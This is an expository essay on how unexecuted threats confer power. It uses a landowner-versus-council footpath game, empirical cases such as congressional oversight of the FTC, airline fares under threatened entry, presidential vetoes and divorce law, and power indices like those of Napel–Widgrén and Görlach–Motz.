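Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality at every turn guarantees the backward-induction outcome, and Stalnaker proved that it does not. The two results are compatible because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if Bob's turn came" differently. Aumann holds the players' beliefs about each other fixed when he evaluates a turn that play never reaches, while Stalnaker lets them change.

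Balkenborg and Winter later showed, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, that backward induction requires each player to know that the others will be rational at later turns, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) distinguish what players do from what they planned to do, so a player can regard a surprising move as unintended. They obtain backward induction when players plan optimally, expect others to follow their plans from then on, and are sure that everyone else thinks the same way. Bob therefore has to assume that Ann's past moves don't help predict her future ones. This is reasonable if a surprising move was a slip of the hand, but not if Ann misunderstood the game, and Bob can judge which is more likely only if he knows something about Ann.

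This dispute does not arise in the footpath game because no one moves after the council. The landowner needs to know that the council will act on its payoffs, but the council can decide whether to sue without knowing anything about the landowner. If the landowner could appeal after a lawsuit, the council would have to guess whether someone reckless enough to put up the fence would also be reckless enough to appeal.

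### Compliance that rests on a mistake

Even in the simple game, the landowner acts on what they think the council would do, which may differ from what it would actually do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows for this difference. Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the equilibrium path but may be wrong about anything off it.

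In the empty version, if the landowner is certain that the council would sue, even though it would let the fence stand, they expect a payoff of 0 from defiance, so they comply and get 1. Every year the path stays open and there is no lawsuit, as they predicted, so nothing they observe reveals that they could have had 2.

These strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium, because defiance would be the landowner's best reply to a council that yields. In the Nash equilibrium with an empty threat, the council's strategy was at least to punish. Here it has no such plan, and it may not even know that the landowner fears one. (An observer who sees only the compliance cannot distinguish the two cases. Fudenberg and Levine also stated conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*,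 found a counterexample.)

In the credible version, a landowner who makes the opposite mistake and expects the council to yield puts up a fence, loses the lawsuit and learns that the expectation was wrong. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) draws a similar contrast for economic policy. A government will see the bad results if a false belief leads it to adopt a bad policy, but it gets no new data if a false belief leads it to reject a good one.

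In their example, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor that threatens to withdraw its investment. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. An international agency studies the record and concludes that a country's welfare is 0 without monopolies, against an average of 3.3 with them. But if both countries refused together, the investor would stay and welfare would be 4 in each. The recorded withdrawals are real, but they are responses to a refusal by one country alone, and the agency wrongly treats them as evidence about a joint refusal.

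If the agency knew the investor's payoffs, it could correct its mistake without any experiment, by working out that investing under competition is still profitable. Similarly, the landowner can keep fearing an empty threat only while unsure what a lawsuit would cost the council or whether the council would act on that cost.

### Which false fears survive testing

A landowner who is unsure how the council would respond could put up a fence once to find out. Suppose the council's response never changes, and the landowner values next year's payoff at *δ* times this year's. If the council sues, the landowner loses 1. If it yields, the landowner gains 1 this year and in every later year, which is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) in total. If *y* is the probability that the council would yield, the test is worthwhile when *y* is above (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*). This threshold is one half for someone who cares only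 about this year, about 9% for *δ* = 0.9 and about 1% for *δ* = 0.99. A landowner who is 95% sure of a lawsuit would never test the council if *δ* is 0.9, but would if it is 0.99.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, study which false beliefs, or "superstitions", remain in a whole society despite such experiments when players live long and are very patient. Each role in the game has a large population in which young players replace old ones, and players meet at random each period. They begin with beliefs that rule nothing out, update them by Bayes' rule, and experiment when the information is worth the payoff they give up to get it.

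Fudenberg and Levine take an example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house, but if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law made sense to people who believed that the river drowned the guilty and spared the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why a ruler would use this procedure instead of teaching everyone that lightning strikes criminals.

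They argue that the lightning story would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes, find that lightning struck them no more often than it struck anyone else, and carry on. With the river, young people who try crime face an accuser and a real risk of drowning, so they learn that crime leaves them worse off. The accusers hold the false belief that the river would expose a lie, so they tell the truth. They get to act only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so learning what happens when they lie would seldom help them. They therefore do not experiment, and the superstition survives.

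In general, patient players discover false beliefs about what happens one step off the equilibrium path, but false beliefs about what happens two or more steps off it can persist. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves a stronger result for games with at most two moves, no chance events and no ties between a player's own options. In these games, the outcomes that survive are exactly the subgame-perfect ones. The footpath game meets these conditions, so in its empty version, landowners keep complying out of mistaken fear only if they are too impatient to test that fear.

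Adding a third player can make compliance last in the empty version. Suppose that if the council lets a fence stand, voters decide whether to remove the council from office, which would give it −2. The voters would keep the council, but it believes they would remove it, so it would sue, which would lower its payoff by 1. Landowners who test the council end up in court and learn that the threat is real. The council is wrong about what would happen if it yielded, but it has little reason to find out because it rarely faces a fence. Everyone complies because the council would sue, though it would regret suing if it knew the voters better.

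These results depend on how often people stray for other reasons. For any given degree of patience, the superstition survives if accidental crime is rare enough. But if play reaches every point a fixed fraction of the time, sufficiently patient players learn the truth about every point. The model also assumes that what a player learns survives a fatal punishment, for instance because each "player" is a family or a gang. Because the model matches strangers at random, a council gains nothing by suing one landowner to deter others. A council with a reputation to protect might sue because it knew the landowner was testing it.

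Selection can also remove a false belief without anyone deliberately testing it. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) model generations in which ways of seeing the world spread if they lead to better actions. A more accurate view can fail to spread if those who adopt it do worse. In the empty version, a landowner who correctly doubts the threat gets 2 instead of 1, so the doubt should spread.

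### The council's disposition or the landowner's expectation

The council's power could lie in what it would do or in what the landowner expects it to do. The table shows the combinations of the two, with the landowner's payoff listed first and the council's second.

| | Landowner expects a lawsuit | Landowner expects no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Council would sue | Landowner complies (1, 3) | Landowner defies and council sues (0, 1) |
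| Council would yield | Landowner complies (1, 3) | Landowner defies (2, 0) |

The landowner's choice depends only on what the landowner expects the council to do. If the council would sue but nobody believes it would, it can punish the landowner for closing the path but cannot keep the path open. Dahl's definition of power concerns what the other party does, so under that definition the example favors locating the council's power in the landowner's expectation.

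However, that answer must be restricted to expectations about the council's own response. A landowner in the no-response version might keep the path open for fear of lightning, and the council would get 3 without having any power over the landowner. The test is whether the landowner would put up the fence on hearing that the council had lost its right to sue. A landowner who had feared a lawsuit would, while one who feared lightning would not.

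The case for the disposition is that it determines how long the power lasts. A council that would yield loses its power once someone tests it, while one that would sue keeps it. But this matters only if people do test the council. If a challenger would lose too much by testing it, or if the decisive mistake lies two steps off the path of play, power based on a false expectation can last as long as any other. The expectation therefore seems better for judging whether the council has power now, and the disposition for judging whether that power would withstand a challenge.

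The choice changes what one has to measure. Suppose 100 landowners face councils with the payoffs of the empty version, and 70 of them comply because they think a lawsuit is more likely than not. Without any right to sue, all 100 would defy the councils. By Dahl's subtraction, the councils' power is 0.70 if one uses the landowners' actual expectations and 0 if one uses what the councils would do. Finding the first number requires knowing the landowners' beliefs, while finding the second requires working out the councils' response from their payoffs or observing how they respond to an actual fence. In a game like the centipede, payoffs alone don't determine the response, because it also depends on how the responder would interpret the unexpected move.

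A measure based on subgame-perfect equilibrium assumes that expectations match dispositions, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Whenever they differ, it gives the wrong answer about compliance, whether the landowner wrongly expects the council to sue or wrongly expects it to yield.

The difference may persist even among AI systems that can inspect each other's programs to see what the other would do. DiGiovanni gives a reason for this in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. Suppose Alice and Bob, two AI systems, each commit to a program that will bargain for them, and Bob can look at Alice's before choosing his own. Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more if Bob looked first, because someone who looks is probably prepared to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking, at the risk of a conflict. Reading Alice's program would then reveal how it would respond to Bob,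 but not what Bob expected when he committed.

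## How can power that leaves no trace in behaviour be observed?

A walker who finds the footpath open every day can't tell whether the council has any power over the landowner. The landowner may want a fence but fear a lawsuit, or may prefer an open path anyway. Suppose one landowner has the payoffs used so far, while a neighbor would get 0.5 from a fence that the council let stand and 1 from leaving the path open. The neighbor would leave the path open even if the council had no right to sue. Both paths stay open and nobody goes to court, so further walks would not show which landowner the threat deters. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observations.

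Levi and Weingast, in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, describe the same problem between two countries. One keeps a large, expensive army, and the other does not attack. The army may be keeping the peace, or it may be a waste of money because the other country never wanted to attack. Levi and Weingast conclude that researchers have to look outside the game for evidence of what the other country believes.

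The problem is worse for an observer who sees only the punishments. A council that never sues may be one that everybody obeys or one that lets every fence stand. The court records are the same in both cases, but anyone who walks the paths can see whether they are fenced off.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Many scholars of American regulation relied on evidence like the court records. Congress writes the laws that government agencies apply, and its committees oversee the agencies. By the 1970s, scholars commonly thought the agencies ran themselves, because committees rarely held hearings about them, paid little attention to their budgets and appointments, and knew little about their work.

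Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested this view on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Their shorter account of the research, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains why the usual evidence, a lack of congressional hearings, is what we would expect whether Congress controls an agency or ignores it. Committees can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments before any public hearing, and have their staff monitor it informally. They can also hold hostile hearings in reserve as a "club behind the door", and the more effective this threat is, the less often they need to carry it out.

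Weingast and Moran looked instead at whether the FTC's work changed when its overseers' preferences changed. They measured those preferences with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives legislators for their votes. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs was more liberal by this measure, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

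Weingast and Moran used the same idea to explain a public quarrel between Congress and the FTC. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many activist cases under way, and its new chairman had been chief of staff of the parent committee under the old leadership. In 1979 the Senate publicly attacked the agency, and over the next two years Congress halted its plan to restrict advertising to children and its most controversial investigations. In Weingast and Moran's account, the agency had followed the old subcommittee and could not change course quickly enough for the new one, whereas the press described a runaway agency that Congress had finally brought under control. Under Friedrich's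 rule of anticipated reactions, such a rare reversal is also a sign of regular influence.

Terry Moe criticized this work in 1987, arguing that a lack of sanctions cannot by itself show control, because a Congress that could not control its agencies might also impose none. Weingast and Moran's own reasoning supports his point, since they say a lack of sanctions fits both theories. A commentary published by AIER, an American free-market research institute, compares Congress's power to rewrite an agency's statute to nuclear weapons, so powerful that the threat alone is enough. This may be true, but Congress's infrequent use of the power is not evidence for it.

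The case for control therefore depends on the link between the ratings and the caseload. Moe also objected that the research left out other influences on the FTC, including the president and the agency's own leaders. The consumer movement could have produced the same link by both helping liberal senators and persuading FTC officials. The officials might then have brought the same cases even if the subcommittee had no way to punish them. Senators might also have influenced the agency without a threat, by helping install people who already shared their aims.

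A threat also fails if its holder wouldn't notice defiance. In his later article on political institutions, Moe notes that an agent usually has expertise its principal lacks and takes actions the principal cannot observe. An FTC lawyer who quietly drops a case the subcommittee would have liked runs little risk of a hearing.

Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, add that Congress may acquiesce, letting an agency or a president go ahead because stopping them would be too hard, even though it neither delegated the decision nor got what it wanted. They quote Moe's remark that "this kind of control may make legislators happy" but explains little about why agencies act as they do.

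When a threat leaves no trace in behaviour, researchers can ask the people who would face the sanctions. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives about who influenced their agencies' policies. They found that Congress had less influence relative to the president when more committees oversaw an agency, although more committees would presumably mean more hearings. A threat that is never carried out works through officials' expectations, and a survey comes closer to measuring these than a count of hearings does. But officials may misjudge their own motives, and they may name Congress as an influence because it persuades them rather than because they fear it.

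### Changing the response

A more direct method is to find a case in which the unplayed response changed and see whether behavior changed with it. Suppose the council loses its right to sue. The first landowner, who wanted a fence all along, puts one up, while the neighbor leaves the path open as before. The council never sues either of them, but their different reactions show that the threat of a lawsuit had deterred only the first landowner.

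For this to work, the landowners have to know about the change, and nothing else that affects fences can change at the same time. If the council lost its right to sue in the same month that sheep began to wander off the path, new fences would be weak evidence that its threat had worked. The council also can't have given up suing because landowners had already lost interest in fences, since the paths would then stay open even if the old threat had worked.

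Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret. The first landowner complies as long as the probability of a lawsuit is above one half. If budget cuts lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the landowner still keeps the path open, and still only because of the threat. Behaviour that can change by degrees, such as a price, is more likely to show the effect of a small change in a threat.

Historians often have only one case and no such change to study. Barry Weingast addressed this problem in a 1996 essay on using "off-the-path" behavior to study historical counterfactuals. The researcher first writes down the players, their aims and the order of their choices, then works out what each would have done if another had acted differently. The equilibrium limits the researcher's assumptions because each player's beliefs about an untaken path must be consistent with the others' strategies. In the example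 of the two countries, fear of retaliation can't explain the peace if the country with the army would not have fought back.

Levi and Weingast argue that researchers can usually check whether a model of a unique case is right by testing its other implications. Their example is Weingast's account of the "balance rule" before the American Civil War, under which Congress admitted free and slave states in pairs so that each side kept a veto over national policy. The rule was unique and broke down in the 1850s, so researchers can't test its effect by comparing many such rules. But the model also predicts what politicians would have done if events had gone differently, and researchers can check these predictions against the politicians' known aims and calculations. The method is weakest where people held false beliefs about the path not taken, because it infers their beliefs from the equilibrium.

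### Fares on routes that a rival might enter

Airlines offer many cases of the same change. In the 1990s Southwest Airlines was growing fast in the United States, and fares usually fell when it entered a route. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, looked for routes that Southwest did not yet fly although it had begun to serve both airports. It had an 18.5% chance of starting such a route in a given quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one of the airports.

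Using a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004, they followed the major airlines' fares on 704 such routes. Compared with two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport, fares on the threatened routes were 17% lower by the quarter in which it arrived there, and 29% lower some time after it had started flying the route. More than half of the total fall therefore came before Southwest carried any passengers on the route.

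Southwest might have chosen airports where costs were falling for everyone. To check this, Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for the same airlines' fares from the same airports to places that Southwest did not serve. The early fall in fares was still 15%. They also found no significant change in fares on routes to nearby airports that Southwest did not use, such as Chicago O'Hare when Southwest threatened a route to Chicago Midway.

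However, Southwest went on to enter 533 of the 704 routes during the period. The airlines may have cut fares to prepare for a rival they could not stop, for instance by building customer loyalty. If so, Southwest had no power over them in the sense used here, because it would have entered whatever they did. The fare cuts were a response to a threat only if the airlines believed that high fares would make entry more likely.

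Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether fare cuts were meant to deter Southwest by examining 223 routes that it began flying in the same quarter it reached the route's second airport. Southwest had announced these routes in advance, so deterrence was practically impossible. Fares there did not fall significantly before entry, which suggests that the cuts elsewhere were meant to deter. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equally large cuts on both sets of routes, and Goolsbee and Syverson call the evidence on motives mixed.

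Later data also cast doubt on the size of the effect. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (Lawford, 2025) used a similar design for 1999 to 2022 and found 78 threatened routes. The table shows how far fares had fallen, each time from their level two to three years before Southwest served both airports.

| Stage | Goolsbee and Syverson, 1993–2004 | Lawford, 1999–2022 |
|---|---|---|
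| Southwest begins serving the second airport | 17% | no significant fall |
| Three or more quarters later, still not flying the route | 24% | 4% |
| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% | 16% |
| Later, with Southwest on the route | 29% | 18% |

In Lawford's data, fares were 6–8% lower in the first two quarters after Southwest reached both airports. This early fall is not statistically significant after allowing for correlation between an airline's fares on the same route from one quarter to the next. The falls after Southwest actually entered the route are significant with or without this adjustment. The airlines also added seats, up to six quarters before Southwest reached the second airport, whereas Goolsbee and Syverson found no clear increase in capacity.

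Lawford points out that fares in Goolsbee and Syverson's sample were already 13% lower before Southwest reached the second airport, which may weaken their result. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute the drop to Southwest's public announcements, which came months ahead, and to what insiders learned even earlier. Southwest may instead have picked routes on which fares were falling anyway. Lawford thinks anticipation is more likely, but other studies he reviews differ on whether there was any cut before entry. His own sample is also limited, since nearly 60% of its threatened routes come from Southwest's arrival at two airports, Denver and Atlanta. There is much stronger evidence that airlines react to a competitor on the route than to one that might come.

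### Vetoes that presidents rarely use

An American president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Whittington and Carpenter recall that when Bill Clinton's party lost Congress and some foreign newspapers called him a figurehead, he cited the veto as the reason he was not one. Presidents veto only a small share of bills, but that share is a poor measure of how much the veto matters.

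As in Widgrén and Napel's vote on a line of policies, a president accepts only bills at least as close to their favorite policy as current law is. Suppose current law is at 10 and Congress wants 0. Congress passes a bill at 4 if the president's favorite is 7, and at 0 if the president's favorite is 2. Neither president vetoes anything, but the first has moved the law four points from where Congress wanted it, so the veto's effect can be observed in the content of bills.

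Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) studies presidents from Truman to the first Bush. Vetoes were rare overall, but presidents vetoed about one in five of the most important bills when the other party controlled Congress. Cameron also followed bills through successive versions and found that Congress often gave ground after a veto or a threat of one. In the simple model, Congress knows exactly what the president will sign, so there are no vetoes. Cameron explains the actual vetoes by Congress's uncertainty about what the president will sign. A veto can also make a president look harder to satisfy, just as an early lawsuit by the council in the game with 20 landowners can make later landowners more cautious.

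Comparing two versions of one bill keeps the subject the same, but it does not isolate the veto's effect. Congress may change a bill because public opinion has turned or because it needs more votes to override. Presidents may also threaten bills on which they expect Congress to compromise anyway. If congressional leaders write an acceptable bill from the start, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so the method misses cases in which the veto shaped the bill without anyone mentioning it.

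### Divorce without consent

A change in the law can alter a threat for many people at once. In most American states, a married person who wanted a divorce once needed either the other spouse's consent or proof of wrongdoing. A California bill signed in 1969 introduced unilateral divorce, which requires neither, and many states followed at different times. Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, used these differences in timing to estimate the new right's effects within families.

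In states that introduced unilateral divorce, domestic violence fell by roughly 30% for both men and women, and female suicide fell by 8–16%. *Divorce Laws and Family Violence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a long-run fall in female suicide of around 20%. In that version, Stevenson and Wolfers found no significant effect on male suicide. They found suggestive evidence that partners murdered fewer women, but no discernible change for men.

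The staggered timing helps to rule out nationwide trends, because those would also have affected states that had not yet changed their laws. It is less useful for ruling out other changes in the same states at about the same time, such as better policing or more shelters for abused women. States that reformed early may also have been changing in other ways.

Even if the laws caused the whole decline, they could have done so in two ways, both of which Stevenson and Wolfers describe. Suppose ten of every 100 marriages are violent. If three victims use the new law to leave, the number of violent marriages falls by 30%. If three abusers instead stop because their spouses could now leave, the number falls by the same amount, but no one has divorced. Only the second fall comes from an unplayed response. To tell how much each contributed, one would need to know how violence changed in the marriages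 that continued.

### A letter about compulsory services

Random assignment removes much of the doubt about other causes. Under an American program, state offices predict which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and require some of them to attend employment and training services. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) studied an experiment that randomly selected which claimants had to attend, so the two groups should have been alike on average apart from the requirement.

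Those who had to attend received benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and later earned over $1,050 more. Black and colleagues found that most of the effect came from a sharp rise in the number of people who left the program early. They reported in their 2002 working paper that these departures coincided with when claimants learned of the requirement, rather than with the services themselves. People who left at that point never attended, so training can't explain why they left.

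This closely resembles the comparison between the credible and no-response versions of the footpath game. A claimant can avoid the services by leaving, just as the landowner can avoid a lawsuit by keeping the path open. The office requires services of those who stay, so it carries out its response against some people while others avoid it.

The experiment measures the effect of being called in, but claimants may have reacted to more than the prospect of a tedious appointment. Some may have taken the letter as a sign that the office was checking claims more closely, and feared losing benefits to which they were not entitled. Others may have found it a useful reminder to look for work. The rise in earnings suggests that many found jobs sooner rather than merely giving up their benefits, but it does not show why. An experiment with different letters, some mentioning only closer checks, could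 separate these reasons.

### Only the right to refuse

A laboratory experiment can change how one player can respond to another while keeping almost everything else the same. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the dictator game, the first player's division is final. The sum and the possible proposals are the same in both games, so any difference in what people offer should come from the right to refuse.

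In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994), Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared ultimatum and dictator games to test whether proposers make generous ultimatum offers only out of fairness. If so, dictators should give away just as much. When real money was at stake, ultimatum proposers mostly offered half or close to it, while dictators gave away less than a quarter on average, and many gave nothing. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 made no significant difference to the results.

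With $10 at stake, the right to refuse was therefore worth roughly $2 to the responder. The rest of the offer can't be credited to that right, because dictators gave something even without any threat. Most responders who benefited from the right never used it. As with the quit move in Weg and Zwick's experiment, they were offered more when they had the threat, even though they wouldn't have gained any money by carrying it out.

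The comparison shows that generosity isn't the only reason for high offers, but not that fear of refusal explains the whole difference. Giving the other player a say may make the game feel like a negotiation between equals, in which half seems the proper offer, while a dictator may see any gift as charity. An experimenter could test this by asking proposers, before they choose, how likely they think each offer is to be refused. If proposers who expect even low offers to be accepted still offer half, the right to refuse has influenced them by changing what they consider fair, not by making them fear refusal.

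## How have game theorists and political scientists measured it?

An experimenter can take away a player's right to refuse and see what changes. Someone who already knows the players' options and payoffs can make such comparisons on paper, and economists and political scientists have proposed several formulas for this. A formula may be based on how close the outcome is to what a player wants, how the outcome would change if the player wanted something else, which outcomes the player could bring about, or how much the player's threats are worth in a bargain.

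These formulas were designed for parliaments, cartels and corrupt officials, but they can also measure the council's power in the footpath game. The payoffs, with the landowner's first and the council's second, are (1, 3) if the landowner complies and (2, 0) if the landowner builds a fence and the council doesn't sue. If the council sues, they are (0, 1) in the version where its threat is credible and (0, −1) in the version where it is empty.

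### Success and luck

In the 1990s the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticized studies of the European Union that used the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices of voting power, because the indices leave out what governments want and how the rules let them act strategically. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt responded in 1999 with the strategic power index, which uses the equilibria of a game.

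The index treats policies as points in a space, such as a line, and gives each player a favorite policy there. The analyst draws the favorites and the current policy at random, finds the equilibrium policy for each draw, and averages its distance from player *i*'s favorite. Call this average Δᵢ, and let Δ₀ be the same average for a dummy player, who has a randomly drawn favorite but no part in the decision. Player *i*'s power is then

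Ψᵢ = (Δ₀ − Δᵢ) / Δ₀.

A player who always gets its favorite policy scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

The strategic power index is most useful where one player controls the agenda. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend it using an EU procedure in which the European Commission proposed a law and every member of the Council could veto it. With five Council members, the standard voting indices give each of the six players 1/6, because any of them can block a law. But the Commission decides what the others vote on, and in this example it gets exactly the law it wants because every Council member prefers that law to the current one. The strategic power index includes this advantage because it uses the equilibrium policy. For the vote that A can win with the support of either B or C, it gives A a score of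 1 and B and C scores of 0.

A player can also get what it wants without having any power. The political theorist Brian Barry expressed this in 1980 as a formula in which success equals luck plus decisiveness. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that the strategic power index measures success. They imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no say. Because his tastes resemble the leader's, the group's activity is closer on average to what he wants than to what the voting boys want, so he scores higher on the index than they do.

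Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that the little brother is merely lucky, and that luck averages out if the analyst draws every favorite independently, with all policies equally likely. They say the same about another of Napel and Widgrén's examples, in which three voters choose among the policies −1, 0 and 1 by majority. The current policy is 0, and one voter always wants 0. That voter's average distance from the result is 2/9, against 4/9 for the other two, and it remains 2/9 if the voter loses the vote. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg point out that the example fixes the current policy and this voter's favorite, which their index would draw at random, so it covers only 9 of 81 possible combinations.

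If the analyst draws all preferences at random, however, the index depends only on the game form, so the council gets the same score in the credible and empty versions. Suppose each player is equally likely to rank the three endings in any order, and count the distance as 0 if a player gets their favorite ending and 1 otherwise. The landowner chooses between complying and whichever response to a fence the council prefers. The average distance is then 1/3 for the landowner, 1/2 for the council and 2/3 for the dummy, so the landowner scores 1/2 and the council 1/4. If the council cannot sue, only two endings remain and the landowner always gets the one they prefer, so the landowner scores 1 and the council 0.

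The right to sue therefore raises the council's score from 0 to 1/4, even if the council would never use it. If an analyst used the players' actual preferences instead, the council would get its favorite ending only in the credible version. But it would also get that ending from the neighbor who prefers an open path anyway, even without a right to sue, so luck would again count as power.

### Changing what a player wants

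Napel and Widgrén propose asking how the outcome would change if the player wanted something different. If *x*\* is the equilibrium policy and λᵢ is player *i*'s favorite, that player's power is the rate at which the policy follows a small change in the favorite:

*D*ᵢ = ∂*x*\* / ∂λᵢ.

The little brother scores 0 because the group would do the same thing if his tastes changed. When three voters choose a policy on a line by majority, the equilibrium policy is the middle voter's favorite. The middle voter has power 1 and the others have 0, even if one of them wants almost the same policy as the middle voter.

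This measure can detect the effect of a refusal that never happens. Suppose a proposer makes a single proposal to five voters and needs four votes. Policies run from 0 to 1 and the current policy is 0, so each voter accepts anything up to twice their favorite policy. The proposer can do without the voter with the lowest favorite, but needs the one with the second-lowest. If the proposer wants 1 and the second-lowest voter wants 0.3, the proposal is 0.6, and it passes. If that voter wanted 0.31 instead, the proposal would be 0.62. The proposal moves by twice the change in the voter's favorite, so the voter has power 2, even though the proposal passes. A small change in the proposer's favorite would not move the proposal, so the proposer has power 0. When Napel and Widgrén draw all the favorites at random, average power is 0.625 for the proposer and 0.15 for each voter, or 0.75 for the five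 voters if they act as one body.

They also consider a variant in which a player acts differently while everyone else's actions stay the same. In the footpath game, this gets the council's power backwards. In the credible version, the landowner complies, so switching the council's plan from suing to yielding changes nothing, and its power is 0. In the empty version, the fence is already up, so the council can change the outcome by suing, and its power is positive. The threat works because the landowner would behave differently if the council had a different plan, but the variant holds the landowner's action fixed. Changing the council's preferences instead avoids the problem, as long as the landowner learns of the change and can adapt to it.

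A small change in preferences may not reveal power. If the council's payoff from suing falls from 1 to 0.99, the council would still sue and the landowner would still comply. By this test, the council has no power in any version of the game.

### Replacing one player's preferences with another's

*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) therefore considers larger changes. Its first example is an alliance of three countries, one hawkish, one dovish and one moderate, that adopts the moderate country's policy. The moderate country may have dictated this policy, or the other two may have compromised on it. One can find out by asking what the alliance would do if the moderate country became hawkish or dovish.

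They use the other players' preferences as the alternatives. With two players, let *a* be player 1's actual preferences and *b* player 2's. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be what player 1 would get in equilibrium if player 1 acted on preferences *x* and player 2 on *y*, always valued by player 1's actual preferences. Player 1's power is

ρ₁ = [*V*(*a*, *b*) − *V*(*b*, *b*)] / [*V*(*a*, *a*) − *V*(*b*, *b*)].

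The score is 0 when player 1 does no better than it would if both players had player 2's preferences, and 1 when it does as well as it would if both had player 1's. With more than two players, the formula replaces a player's preferences with those of each of the other players in turn and averages the results.

Görlach and Motz compare their measure with Napel and Widgrén's using an example in which player 1 proposes a policy and player 2 can only accept or reject it. Player 1 wants a policy of 1, player 2 wants 2, and the current policy is 2.5. Player 2 would reject anything below 1.5, because it would be further from 2 than the current policy is. Player 1 therefore offers 1.5, and player 2 accepts. If player 1 wanted 1.01 instead, the offer would still be 1.5, so Napel and Widgrén's measure gives player 1 no power. It gives player 2 a power of 2, because a small change in the policy player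 2 wants changes the lowest offer it would accept by twice as much. Görlach and Motz's formula gives both players a power of 0.5, because 1.5 is halfway between the outcome if both wanted 1, which is 1, and the outcome if both wanted 2, which is 2. Player 2 has this power only because it would reject an offer below 1.5, even though player 1 never makes one.

Görlach and Motz prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. A player has power 0 if its preferences never affect the outcome. A player has power 1 if, whatever preferences it had, the outcome would be the same as if everyone shared them. If a lottery decides which of several games the players play, a player's power is the average of its power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This axiom applies only if the player's payoffs when everyone agrees are the same in each game. Power does not change if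 the analyst adds to the list of preferences that players might have. If a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect in one game as a large change in another, the player has proportionally more power in the first game.

In another of their examples, power in this sense differs sharply from a player's expected share. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets a whole cake. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and both get nothing if player 1 rejects it. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is 0.9, but its power is 0, because the division would be the same if player 1 wanted player 2 to have the cake. Player 2 expects only a tenth of the cake but has power 1, because it decides the division whenever chance hasn't given the cake to player 1.

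For cartels whose members cannot pay each other, the formula for a firm's power reduces to its profit in the cartel divided by the profit it would make as a monopolist. A firm that earns 2 in the cartel and would earn 4 as a monopolist has power 0.5, while one that earns 6 and would earn 20 has only 0.3.

In every version of the footpath game, the path would stay open if both players had the council's preferences, and a fence would stand if both had the landowner's. In the credible version the path stays open, so the council's power is (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1 and the landowner's is (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. In the empty version the fence stands, so the council's power is (0 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0 and the landowner's is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. The scores are the same in the no-response version. The council therefore has power only when its threat changes what the landowner does. For the neighbor who wants the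 path open anyway, the measure is undefined because the numerator and denominator are both 0. Görlach and Motz apply their measure only to games in which the players' interests conflict.

The council's score of 0 in the empty version depends on which preferences the formula substitutes for the council's own. Substituting the landowner's changes nothing, because the landowner also prefers an undisturbed fence to a lawsuit. If the council instead had its preferences from the credible version, the landowner would comply. Görlach and Motz do not consider this substitution because no player in the game has those preferences.

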